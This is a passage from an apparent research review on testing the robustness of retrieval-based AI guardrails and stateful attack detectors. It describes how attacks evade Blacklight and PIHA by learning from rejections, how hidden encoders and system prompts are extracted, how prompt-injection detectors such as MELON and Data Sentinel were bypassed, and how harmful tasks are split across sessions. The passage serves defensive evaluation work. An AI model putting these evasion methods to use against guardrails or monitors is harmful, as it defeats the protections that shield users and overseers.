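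For a plain vote with k = 1, the smallest change that flips the result can be computed exactly, which shows how far off an attack's estimate is. On images of 3s and 5s, the exact average was 2.48. The 2019 attack gave 3.43, overstating robustness by about 39%, and the improved attack gave 2.75, overstating it by 11%. The exact calculation took about 30 hours, while the two attacks took one and five minutes. For larger k, the exact calculation becomes infeasible because the number of neighbour combinations to check grows exponentially. Testers of most real systems therefore have only the attack results and can't tell how much these overstate robustness.

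The table shows the average smallest change that each attack found for classifiers trained on all ten digits. "Hardened" means the underlying network was trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training).

| Classifier | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote on pixels, k = 5 | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| The same, hardened | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Single-layer version | 2.10 | 1.52 |
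| The same, hardened | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues' defence | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| The same, hardened | 2.70 | 2.40 |

A hardened network with no neighbour search scored 2.83 under a standard gradient attack. Two of the neighbour-based classifiers looked more robust than that under the 2019 attack, but none did under the 2020 attack. The plain vote also fell from first to fourth in the ranking.

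All three hardened defences also scored below the hardened network on its own, so the neighbour search showed no sign of adding protection. The comparison is imperfect because the network on its own faced a different attack. With an ordinary network, two of the three neighbour-based defences scored higher than the network alone (1.40), but Dubey and colleagues' defence didn't.

For that last result, Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the defence themselves and tested it only on small images of digits. Dubey and colleagues had designed it for ordinary photographs, and Sitawarin and Wagner say they can't conclude that it would fail on those.

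They also found some support for the credibility score. When they required about 98% of the neighbours to have the wrong label, the average change rose from 1.75 to 3.39, and people could clearly see it. Requiring near-unanimous neighbours made the attack harder, at least for this attack on digits, but the 2019 results suggest it would also reject many ordinary images.

### Looking for repeated queries

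Stateful defences are designed to stop attackers who can only send queries and see the results. Such an attacker usually has to try many slightly different versions of an image to find which changes help. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a system to detect this pattern. It turns each query into an embedding and computes the average distance to the 50 nearest past queries from the same account. If the average is too small, it bans the account. Creating one adversarial example with either of two standard attacks triggered at least 288 bans on average, so an attacker would have needed hundreds of accounts.

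Chen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own system by disguising the queries, for example by changing the brightness each time. Their best disguise, learned by a neural network, succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 bans on average. When they replaced the encoder with a plain comparison of pixels, the same disguise triggered only 12. Most of the protection therefore came from the encoder, which they assumed the attacker would never see. They estimated that learning about it through bans would take thousands of accounts.

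Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, pointed out that attackers can easily get more accounts. Blacklight therefore compares each query with those from all users and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning anyone. It compares fingerprints rather than embeddings. To make a fingerprint, it rounds the image's pixel values, applies a one-way hash (a scrambling function that is impractical to reverse) to many short stretches of the image, and keeps 50 of the results. It rejects a query if at least half of these match those of an earlier query.

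None of five standard attacks succeeded against Blacklight within 100,000 queries on any of four image datasets. Li and colleagues then tested attackers who knew every setting except the random values mixed into the hashes. One of these attackers paused after each rejection until Blacklight cleared its stored hashes. If Blacklight cleared them once a day, the fastest attack would have taken about three years.

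### Learning from rejections

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) identifies a weakness that these defences share. They reject a query if it is too similar to an earlier one and accept it otherwise, so after enough rejections and acceptances the attacker knows roughly how far apart the queries have to be. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence is running, or even that there is one.

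They modified six existing attacks in this way and tested them against Blacklight, PIHA (which fingerprints images differently) and IIoT-SDA (which protects a malware classifier). The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The first two results columns show the best of the six attacks, and the last shows the range across all six.

| Defence and data | Unmodified | Disguised queries | Learning from rejections |
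|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 (tiny photos) | 0% | 33% | 81–99% |
| Blacklight, ImageNet (larger photos) | 0% | 25% | 38–100% |
| Blacklight, CelebA-HQ (faces) | 0% | 14% | 73–100% |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 29% | 35% | 67–99% |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 28% | 22% | 46–100% |
| PIHA, CelebA-HQ | 39% | 0% | 70–100% |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 91% | 14% | 30–100% |

Blacklight shows the clearest reversal, since IIoT-SDA was already weak. One unmodified attack beat IIoT-SDA 91% of the time. The disguised queries that got past Blacklight needed only about two attempts. At that point the store held almost nothing to compare them with, which limits any defence that relies on repetition.

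Feng and colleagues broke the fourth defence, Stateful Detection, by spreading existing attacks over 2 to 21 accounts, and succeeded 98 to 100% of the time. The number of accounts is much lower than in 2019 mainly because these attacks needed far fewer queries. Some were also easier because the attacker could see confidence scores or accept any wrong label.

The defences made attacks slightly more expensive. One attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 900 queries without a defence and 1,500 with Blacklight, and the extra queries would cost less than a dollar at commercial prices. In the most expensive case, the extra cost was about $18.

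Simple repairs didn't help much either. A stricter similarity threshold for Blacklight raised false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of harmless images, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Two other fingerprinting methods missed 96% and 99% of one type of attack. When Blacklight was combined with PIHA, attacks still succeeded 63 to 95% of the time.

### Why a stricter threshold costs so much

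Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain mathematically why a stricter threshold isn't enough. Suppose a defence raises an alarm when two embeddings are within a distance $\tau$ of each other. Let $M$ be the average distance between two harmless images, and suppose the encoder multiplies distances by a factor between $K_L$ and $K_U$. If $f$ is the chance of a false alarm for a pair of harmless images, then $\tau$ can be at most $K_U M/(1-f)$, because a larger threshold would catch too many harmless pairs. An attacker's change $\delta$ can only raise an alarm if it is no larger than $\tau/K_L$. Putting these together gives

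$$P(\text{detection})\ \le\ P\!\left(\|\delta\|\le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-f}\right)$$

An attacker who spreads queries further apart makes $\delta$ larger and detection less likely. The defender can compensate only by accepting more false alarms or by finding an encoder that separates attacks from harmless queries better. The limit is very loose. Even when $f$ is small, the right-hand side allows the defence to catch any change smaller than the average distance between two unrelated images, and real attacks use much smaller changes. The inequality assumes a smooth encoder, which Blacklight and PIHA don't have.

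Hooda and colleagues varied the thresholds of both defences on up to a million images. They consistently found that catching the same share of attack queries caused more false alarms when those queries were further apart.

### Newer designs

More recent designs judge a whole series of queries instead of comparing them one at a time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network. An attack tends to produce clusters that move step by step in one direction, while harmless queries mostly stay unconnected. Feng and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 4.1% against this system, compared with 77.6% against Blacklight and 87.7% against PIHA.

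On three of the four datasets, the new system used PIHA's fingerprints, so the improvement came from how it used the similarities, not from a better way of measuring them. In the worst case, 20% of attacks still succeeded, because some finished within ten queries and the system examines only groups of more than 15. The attack received the system's rejections, but its designers built it to find a threshold for single queries, not to hide a pattern across many. The 4.1% could therefore be too optimistic, as Blacklight's 0% was.

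In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (June 2026), Lee, Fang and Chang reported another way to evade Blacklight. Blacklight compares fingerprints as a quick substitute for properly comparing two images, and an attacker can make the fingerprints differ while the images still look alike. This takes far less probing than Feng and colleagues' method. Blacklight's developers had considered a similar attack and concluded that the changes would soon become too large to be practical.

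Lee and colleagues also tested Blacklight on harmless images that resemble each other, such as successive frames from a security camera. When the queries included these images, Blacklight wrongly flagged an average of 31% of harmless queries in the CIFAR-10 tests and 42% in the ImageNet tests. Its developers had reported a rate under 0.1%, but they had used images that were mostly unrelated to each other. Retuning Blacklight removed the false alarms but reduced the share of attack queries it caught to 67% and 54%.

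Their own system adds a second check. Once it has found at least 15 similar queries, it tests whether the classifier's confidence drifts over the series, as it tends to when an attacker is steering the classifier towards a mistake. The system caught nearly all the attack queries, with average false alarm rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. They report that it also resists Feng and colleagues' attack.

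### How much of this applies to text?

There is a little direct evidence for text. Feng and colleagues tested a text version of Blacklight against an attack that swaps words for synonyms to fool a classifier of film reviews. On 100 reviews, Blacklight reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. As with images, the defence was much weaker against a version of the attack that learned from rejections, which succeeded 78% of the time and changed about 20% of the words on average. The researchers call this preliminary, and changing that many words could easily alter what a review means.

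The smallest-change measurements are harder to transfer to text guardrails. An adversarial image has to look almost the same as the original, so the size of the change is a sensible measure of robustness. A harmful request only has to keep its purpose, so an attacker can rewrite every word. However, words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, which makes the attacker's search less efficient. The 39% figure is therefore evidence that weak attacks can mislead testers, but using it as a correction factor for text guardrails would be a mistake.

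The problem with votes carries over, and kNNGuard is the closest case because it also uses neighbours' votes in several layers of a network. It weights the votes by distance, so the risk score usually changes smoothly as a prompt moves closer to one example and away from another. But if all 13 neighbours in a layer are prompts to reject, the layer's score is exactly 1 whatever the distances are. An attack guided only by the score could get stuck where the risk score is highest, and a tester could mistake this for robustness. A search that uses no gradients could also get stuck, since it too needs some sign that one attempt was better than another.

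RAR rejects any query that is too similar to a flagged document, which is nearly the same decision rule as Blacklight's. RAR's rejections could therefore also reveal its similarity threshold. RAR is worse off in one respect, because an attacker needs to get only one harmful request past it, compared with hundreds of related queries for Blacklight.

Developers could also add a stateful defence to a text guardrail to catch people who keep rewording the same request. It would have little time to detect them, because Query Provenance Analysis took about 20 queries on average to detect an attack on an image classifier, and many of the successful searches against text filters needed no more than that. False alarms could also be a problem, because people often resend or edit their prompts, and many applications send the same template with only a few words changed. A similarity check would rate these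 prompts as close to one another, much like the frames from a security camera.

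## What should a test assume the attacker knows?

A test should assume that the attacker knows how the guardrail works, including its retrieval step. Cryptographers have long made the same assumption about ciphers, and they call it Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that a cipher must not require secrecy, so that it does no harm if the enemy captures it. Only the key, a short value that the sender and receiver can change whenever they like, must stay secret. An army can replace an exposed key the same day, but if it was relying on a hidden design, it has to invent another one and replace its equipment.

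Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, but the secret should generally be easy to replace after a leak, and attackers should not be able to extract any information about it by querying the system. New random numbers for each input can meet both conditions. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

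Few parts of a guardrail with a retrieval step would count as proper secrets. A similarity threshold is easy to change, but attackers can work it out from rejections, as Feng and colleagues did with Blacklight. Changing the encoder requires recomputing every stored embedding and retuning any threshold, and new stored examples must be labeled. A developer could search a random subset of the store for each input, and the choice of subset would be a proper secret. But if a harmful request got through with 10% of the subsets, an attacker who sent it 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting it through at least once.

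### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, which apply to guardrails as follows:

- **White-box access:** the attacker has the weights, can observe the internal states and can compute gradients. For a guardrail with a retrieval step, this should include reading the example store.
- **Black-box access with scores:** the attacker can only send inputs, but gets back a risk score for each one as well as the verdict.
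- **Black-box access with verdicts only:** the attacker learns whether the guardrail allowed or blocked each input, and nothing else.

In the toy store, rewording the harmful request lowered its "block" share from 0.64 to 0.61. An attacker who sees scores knows the rewording helped, while one who sees only verdicts gets "block" both times.

An attacker's access to a guardrail is separate from their knowledge of its design. Someone who has read the paper describing the guardrail may see only its verdicts, while a customer who sees its scores may not know that it retrieves anything. A test report therefore has to state both the access and the knowledge that the test assumes.

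Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. However, passing a white-box test doesn't necessarily mean a guardrail would pass a black-box one. A white-box attack that relies on gradients can fail against a neighbour vote because the vote has no useful gradient, and a black-box search might then do better, so testers with white-box access should run black-box attacks too.

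### What an outsider could learn about each part

| Part | How an outsider might know it | What a tester can then look for |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The developers name it, or queries reveal it | Text that the encoder ignores; embedding collisions (different meanings, nearly the same embedding), which a tester can find without seeing the store |
| Similarity measure | A paper, or a guess among a few common options | Rankings that depend on the length of an embedding as well as its direction |
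| k and any threshold | Published settings, a guess, or repeated rejections | Verdicts that change when one neighbour changes; harmful requests just outside the threshold |
| Stored examples | A public dataset, or a leak by an insider | Kinds of harm with no similar example; harmful requests that land among "allow" examples |
| Decision stage's instructions | Published templates, extraction through queries, or an insider | Inputs that override the instructions; misleading examples that the classifier follows |
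| Update channel | A "report" button, documentation, or a paper | Ways for outsiders to get examples added or relabelled; how long a new attack keeps working |
| Feedback shown to users | Ordinary use of the product | Scores, explanations or rejections that help an attacker improve the next attempt |

An outsider can learn most of this about Class-RAG from a single paper. Chen and colleagues at Meta name the encoder (DRAGON RoBERTa), say they built the main store from the public CoPro dataset, and print their instruction templates in an appendix. They also report that fine-tuning the classifier took less than 3.5 GPU-hours. An outsider could therefore build a similar guardrail with little compute and practise on it without sending Meta any queries. The copy wouldn't be exact, and a production system might use a different store, so some attacks that worked on the copy would fail on the real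 one.

Other stores draw on public material too. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes one filled with jailbreaks from public datasets and prompts found in the wild. The guardrail compares each input with the three most similar entries. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) recommends collecting entries from public repositories, research datasets and red-team exercises, and continuously adding newly discovered attacks. An attacker can download the public part of such a store, but not the results of a company's own red-team exercises.

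An attacker can easily guess k, the number of examples retrieved, because the useful range is small. Chen and colleagues found that Class-RAG's average score on I2P++ was 0.303 with no examples, 0.677 with four, 0.715 with six and 0.721 with eight. More examples also make each check take more compute, so a developer has little reason to retrieve many more than eight. An attacker who doesn't know k could prepare for several values.

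Even the name of an encoder can point a tester to a specific failure. Anyone who knows which sentence encoder kNNGuard uses can look up its 256-token limit. Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on a task where it had to check whether an answer was consistent with a passage placed before it. In every input of more than 1,000 tokens, the encoder cut off both the question and the answer. (The sentence-embedding branch was also close to chance on short inputs, so the cut-off wasn't its only problem.)

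On long content-moderation prompts, the same branch still averaged an AUROC of 0.785. The harmful topic usually ran through the whole prompt, so the first 256 tokens were enough to detect it. A static test on these prompts would have missed the blind spot. A tester who knew the encoder would also include prompts in which only the later text is harmful, and check whether the branch that reads the whole prompt catches them.

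### Can a developer hide the encoder or the instructions?

Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, identified hidden encoders by sending queries to search systems and to chatbots that look up documents before they answer. They tested 53 encoders. The attacker had access to 19 of them and had to name the one in use, or report it as unknown if it was one of the other 34. When the system showed its documents in ranked order, the attacker got all 53 right with 20 queries. When it showed only a written answer, the attacker got 49 right (92.5%) with 190 queries.

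They also tried OpenWebUI, a popular application that rewrites users' queries before searching. With an extra model re-ranking the results, the attacker was right in 44 cases (83%). An attacker who always answered "unknown" would be right 64% of the time, so these percentages are less impressive than they look. Still, the attacker correctly named 16 of the 19 known encoders in the OpenWebUI test, which is far too many to be luck.

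If a guardrail returns only "allow" or "block", its output reveals much less than a written answer would, so identifying its encoder would probably take more queries. But the attacker may not need to identify it. Garra and colleagues tailored queries to each encoder and found that, without special restrictions, many of these queries also worked on other encoders.

Deep and colleagues report that Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI had their full system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) leaked in 2023. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) warns that an attacker can extract a prompt over several turns in which each query looks low-risk. These cases involve chatbots that write freely to the user. Class-RAG outputs a single token, so users would find it much harder to extract its instructions, but an insider could still leak them.

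### Two defences that relied on a secret

MELON and Data Sentinel, the two secret-knowledge defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, are both meant to detect prompt injections.

MELON runs an AI agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a hidden request to summarise the untrusted material. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from that material, and MELON flags it. With an agent based on Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and in 95% when they knew the paper and the implementation.

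Against MELON, 24% of attacks failed when the attacker didn't know the defence and 5% failed when the attacker did, so most of the remaining protection came from secrecy. Even with that secrecy, the defence was weak, since about three in four attacks succeeded. Rewording the hidden request would probably not have helped against the informed attacker either, because knowing that the other run was a summary was enough to find injections that took effect only in the real run. The summary is part of MELON's design, which is much harder to replace than a key.

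Data Sentinel uses something like a key. It asks a detector model to repeat a secret string while ignoring the text it is checking. If the detector repeats the string, Data Sentinel treats the text as safe. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to bypass it in every case. The protected model carried out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

The successful attack they print redefines the user's task without including the secret string, and the detector doesn't flag it. Changing the string would therefore have made no difference. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about this whole type of check and attributes the weakness to a structural flaw that fine-tuning and adversarial training can't easily fix.

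Neither defence has a retrieval step, so the percentages don't carry over to guardrails that have one. The closest case is Stateful Detection, the image defence that got most of its protection from an encoder its developers assumed attackers would never see.

### The case for keeping secrets anyway

Defenders of secrecy can reasonably reply that most attackers aren't researchers with the source code. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) describe attackers who see only a system's decisions as the most relevant threat to real AI systems. This is a judgement about how companies deploy their models, not a count of real attacks. It is plausible for a guardrail behind a commercial service but clearly wrong for one that anyone can download.

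Secrets and rate limits also make attacks slower. If a service allowed 20 queries a day per account, the 190 queries that Garra and colleagues used would take one account ten days, giving the service time to notice the probing. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* proposes a system that links similar queries and looks for growing clusters, so it can catch an extraction attempt even when no single query looks suspicious.

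Tsingenopoulos and colleagues note that attackers can get around some of these restrictions by opening several accounts, using VPNs or working together. Rate limits also don't stop attackers from practicing on a copy. Many successful searches against text filters took only a few dozen queries, which would fit into a day or two even under a strict limit.

A service could also hide its rejections. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built an image defence that returns the second most likely label when it suspects an attack, so the attacker can't easily tell that the defence has responded. It fully withstood the attack by Feng and colleagues, which learns from rejections. But other attacks got past Blacklight without any visible rejection, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that attackers who keep adapting will eventually get around a fixed defence of this kind too. A text guardrail could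 similarly give a vague answer in place of a block notice, but honest users blocked by mistake wouldn't know it and so couldn't report it.

These are good reasons for a company to keep some details private, and another is that a store like ADRAG's contains queries from real users. They are weaker reasons for testing only against uninformed attackers. One person with inside knowledge can find a wording that works and post it online, where others can use it without understanding the guardrail. The number of attackers with white-box access is therefore a poor guide to how many could benefit from a white-box attack.

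Nasr and colleagues recommend that AI companies give human red-teamers the details of any defences in the system. A company can share these details under a confidentiality agreement without making them public.

### Threat models that a report should cover

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a robustness claim is either impossible or trivial to disprove. They also expect attackers to stay within the stated limits. If a developer claims robustness only against outsiders, an attack by an insider is worth knowing about but doesn't refute the claim.

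Six threat models cover the main possibilities for a guardrail with a retrieval step:

| Threat model | Knowledge of the guardrail | What the attacker sees | Control over the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only outsider | None, beyond suspecting that one exists | Verdicts | None |
| Informed outsider | Encoder, similarity measure, k, and public sources of stored examples | Verdicts | None |
| Informed outsider with scores | The same | Verdicts and scores | None |
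| Full-knowledge attacker | Everything, including weights, thresholds and stored examples | All internal values | None |
| Contributor | The same as the informed outsider, and how updates work | Verdicts | Indirect, through reports and other feedback |
| Store insider | Everything | All internal values | Can add, change or relabel examples |

The weakest attacker worth including is an outsider who sees only the guardrail's verdicts and adapts after each failure. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and call resistance to one a bare minimum. That seems right for a headline result, but the outsider is still a useful comparison. The gap between this attacker and an informed one gives a rough estimate of how much the guardrail depends on secrecy. For MELON, the gap between no knowledge and full knowledge was 19 percentage points.

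For a hosted service, the informed outsider is probably the most realistic of the serious attackers. If the product shows scores, the test should let this attacker see them too. If people can download a guardrail together with its store, anyone who does so can be a full-knowledge attacker. A developer should test against the full-knowledge attacker before claiming, without qualification, that a guardrail is robust. The contributor and the store insider matter wherever the store changes after release, because write access allows attacks that are impossible through wording alone.

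Every result also needs a budget, such as the number of queries, accounts and GPU-hours, and for the last two attackers the number of stored examples they can affect. With the same goals and budget, let $R$ be the success rate of the best possible attack under each threat model. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so

$$R_{\text{verdict-only}}\le R_{\text{informed}}\le R_{\text{with scores}}\le R_{\text{full knowledge}}\le R_{\text{store insider}}$$

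The contributor's success rate is between the informed outsider's and the store insider's. Measured rates can fall out of this order because testers rarely find the best attack. If a full-knowledge attack succeeds 40% of the time and a verdict-only attack succeeds 60% of the time on the same goals, the full-knowledge attack was badly designed. The tester should then report at least 60% for both and look for a better attack.

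## How can a test tell a retrieval failure from a classification failure?

When a guardrail with a retrieval step allows a harmful request, the verdict alone doesn't show which part failed. The retrieval step may have returned the wrong examples, or the decision stage may have received good examples and misclassified the request anyway. These failures need different fixes, because a better encoder can improve retrieval but won't help much if the decision stage doesn't use the examples.

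An attacker can cause a retrieval failure by rewording a request, which can change its embedding without changing its purpose. In the toy store, a small rewording made the password-reset question the nearest example to the request about an ex's email, so a guardrail with k = 1 allowed the request.

Rewording can worsen retrieval even when nobody is trying to evade detection. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, had a language model reword 2,005 questions once each. The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 found 69% of the related questions in its top ten results before the rewording and 53% after. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) reports similar losses for systems that look up passages to answer questions. On one dataset, an encoder's top five results contained 72% of the relevant passages for the original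 questions, 67% after the researchers added redundant words, and 48% after they added many typos instead.

### Splitting the miss rate

The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail allows. If $W$ means that retrieval went wrong and $R$ that it went right, then

$$P(\text{miss})=P(W)\,P(\text{miss}\mid W)+P(R)\,P(\text{miss}\mid R)$$

Suppose retrieval fails for 20% of harmful requests, and the guardrail misses half of those requests and 5% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. Ten of every 14 misses follow a retrieval failure, and the other four follow correct retrieval.

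An attacker who learned to misdirect retrieval every time would raise the miss rate from 14% to 50% without changing the decision stage. A second guardrail that misses 14% of requests whether retrieval is right or wrong would get the same score in an ordinary test, but this attack wouldn't raise its miss rate. The overall miss rate therefore can't show how much an attack on retrieval would weaken a guardrail.

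The tester has to decide in advance what counts as wrong retrieval. For a classifier that reads the retrieved examples, a sensible definition is that none of them shows the same kind of harm as the request. Comparing the examples' labels with the correct verdict is easier but cruder. Class-RAG, for example, always retrieves two safe and two unsafe examples, so half of the labels disagree with the correct verdict even when retrieval works. If the guardrail takes a plain majority vote instead, the retrieved labels determine the verdict, so every miss comes from the search or from the contents of the store.

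The formula also doesn't show what caused the misses. Oddly worded requests may be harder both to retrieve examples for and to classify, in which case better examples would only partly help. If the guardrail above would still miss 30% of the requests with failed retrieval when given the right examples, perfect retrieval would lower the miss rate to 10%, not 5%. To find the cause, the tester has to change the examples while keeping the requests the same.

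### Three diagnostic runs

A tester can do this by sending the same requests through the same decision stage under three artificial conditions:

- **No retrieval:** the decision stage sees only the request.
- **Oracle retrieval:** the tester supplies examples already known to be relevant and correctly labelled.
- **Misleading retrieval:** the tester supplies similar-looking examples that point to the wrong verdict.

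The gap between the normal run and the oracle run estimates how many misses better retrieval would prevent. The misleading run estimates how poorly the guardrail would perform if an attacker fully controlled which examples it retrieved. The run without retrieval shows whether retrieval helps at all.

Comparing verdicts request by request gives more detail. The table covers requests that the guardrail missed in the normal run.

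| Without retrieval | With oracle retrieval | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Block | Retrieval failed to supply examples that would have corrected the verdict |
| Block | Block | Retrieval supplied bad examples, and the decision stage trusted them |
| Allow | Allow | The decision stage misses this request even with good examples |
| Block | Allow | Even good examples mislead the decision stage |

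*MIRAGE* (2025) sorts the errors of question-answering systems in much the same way, by comparing answers given with no context, with the right context, and with a mixture of right and irrelevant passages. *RARE* (2025) proposes that a system that can answer correctly without retrieval should still answer correctly whatever it retrieves. A guardrail that met this strict standard would miss no more requests in the misleading run than in the run without retrieval. But developers want the store to be able to overturn verdicts, and a decision stage can't easily tell a correction from a misleading example. A guardrail that people can update by editing its store will therefore probably remain somewhat vulnerable to misleading examples.

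Supplying the examples directly also stops a poor search from distorting the results. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) did this for language models that answer questions from documents. Gemma-3-12B correctly answered 75% of harmful questions when given a document containing the answer, but only 9% when given documents on the same topic that lacked it. An ordinary test whose search step missed the document containing the answer would have made the model look much safer than it was.

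The oracle run assumes that the store contains a suitable example. If it doesn't, the tester should record a gap in the store, because neither the search nor the decision stage could have made up for it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) reports a comparable problem in question answering. Cutting the source texts into small pieces and discarding the shortest ones lost the answers to 23 of 500 questions before any search took place.

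Muthyam's results also show why a retrieval score can't replace a test of the whole system. When the search returned five passages instead of three, the share of questions for which it found the right source rose from 78% to 83%, but the F1 score of the answers fell from 0.540 to 0.426. The model was small and accepted only 512 tokens, so the extra passages may have crowded the input.

### When retrieval leaves a guardrail worse off

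In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, Sun and Zhang (2026) compared moderation with and without retrieval on data from a production system. They tested the classifier, Qwen3-8B, on 934 harmful and 566 harmless inputs. The study also included a run with randomly chosen entries, but no oracle run or deliberately misleading run. Most entries were short rules drawn from past cases, each with the conditions where it applies, a common mistake and what to do instead.

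| Entries supplied | Harmful inputs missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| Random | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| Retrieved for the input | 1.2% | 7.1% |

Retrieval prevented about 29 of the 40 misses, while random entries more than doubled the number of misses. A guardrail whose retrieval fails can therefore do worse than one with no retrieval step. Entries chosen to mislead would probably have caused more misses than random ones.

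The random entries also reduced false alarms, so at least part of their effect was to make the classifier more likely to label any text harmless. This shift is easy to mistake for a change in how well a guardrail tells harmful text from harmless. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) separated the two effects. It tested Jev and Laya, two models that read plain-language instructions but return a choice or a probability instead of written text. Each model judged social media posts with and without the five most similar labelled posts.

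On OLID, a dataset of offensive tweets, the examples raised Jev's AUROC from 0.789 to 0.816 and lowered Laya's from 0.800 to 0.702. Both models received the same examples, so the difference must come from how each model used them. On another dataset, HateXplain, Laya's AUROC fell from 0.604 to 0.515, which is close to chance, yet its F1 score rose slightly. With the examples, Laya flagged far more posts, offensive or not. A tester who counted only missed offensive posts would have recorded an improvement, so each diagnostic run should also report the false refusal rate and, if the guardrail gives scores, the AUROC.

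### Harmful tasks split across sessions

Liao and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of normal and oracle retrieval. They studied an attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking questions, asks them in separate sessions and combines the answers. Their guardrail searches a bank of past questions for ones that may belong to the same task, then uses a language model to judge the new question together with those it found. For the search, they fine-tuned all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to place questions from the same task close together, even when their topics differ.

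The guardrail was tested on the 2,005 reworded questions, 1,102 of which came from harmful tasks. In the oracle run, the guardrail received other questions known to come from the same task. The table shows the results with five neighbours.

| Guardrail model | Harmful caught, normal retrieval | Harmful caught, oracle retrieval | Harmless flagged, normal retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 73.4% | 14.4% |
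| Qwen3-8B | 74.1% | 76.8% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.5% | 62.3% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.5% | 77.5% | 9.0% |

Qwen3-14B missed 457 harmful questions with normal retrieval and about 415 with the oracle. Replacing the search with the oracle would therefore have prevented only about 9% of its misses, even though the search found only about half of the related questions in its top five results. Most of the remaining misses were failures of the decision stage.

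The 9% could understate how much retrieval was to blame, because the oracle picked related questions at random instead of the most revealing ones. With a single neighbour, normal retrieval beat the oracle, catching 38.8% of harmful questions against 28.0%. The test also had no run without retrieval. The guardrail received only the neighbours' texts, without labels, so the result may not carry over to a store of labelled examples.

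In Liao and colleagues' results for Qwen3-14B, the choice of guardrail model seems to matter more than the quality of retrieval, although they conclude that retrieval quality matters most in their system. With Qwen3-14B as the guardrail model, the system caught 58.5% of harmful questions using their encoder and 54.8% using the best off-the-shelf encoder. Keeping their encoder but switching the guardrail model to Llama-3.1-8B raised the figure to 76.5%. Some of that gain came from flagging questions more readily, since false alarms also rose from 3.5% to 9.0%.

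A separate test measured retrieval alone, with the questions mixed into 50,000 unrelated queries from real users. The top result came from the right task 96% of the time. Adding five similar-looking questions from other tasks for each test question lowered this to 77%.

The errors also occurred mainly on the harmful tasks. With the lookalikes and some other competing tasks in the bank, the five encoders ranked a question from the right task first for 88 to 96% of harmless questions but only 51 to 62% of harmful ones. A tester should measure wrong retrieval on harmful requests separately, because an average over all requests can hide most of the problem.

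### Misleading examples in hate speech

Guo and colleagues found that 71% of the contexts ADRAG retrieved on Dynahate, a hate-speech dataset, were misleading because the query and the retrieved example had different labels. ADRAG matched a harmless query with a harmful example in 35% of all pairs, and a harmful query with a harmless example in 36%. Bad retrieval on this dataset could therefore cause false refusals as easily as misses. On the four other datasets they checked, between 1% and 20% of pairs had mismatched labels.

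Some of these mismatches have causes other than the encoder. Guo and colleagues partly blame inconsistent labelling in Dynahate, and a better search won't help if two nearly identical sentences have opposite labels. The guardrail also ignored examples below a similarity threshold of 0.85, which left 41% of Dynahate inputs with no example.

Adding retrieval lowered the F1 score on Dynahate, and training on corrupted contexts recovered about four-fifths of that drop. However, the version with this training also used a looser threshold of 0.6, which gave almost every input an example, so the training may not explain the whole recovery. A fair comparison would use the same threshold for both versions.

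Mismatched labels don't explain every loss either. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, only 1% of pairs were mismatched, but retrieval without the special training still lowered the score from 0.638 to 0.622.

Guo and colleagues made their corrupted contexts by switching encoders, loosening the similarity threshold, adding small errors to the text, and having a language model write contradictory examples. A tester could use the same methods to prepare a misleading run, as long as the guardrail hadn't been trained on the resulting examples.

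### Harmless documents in a guardrail's context

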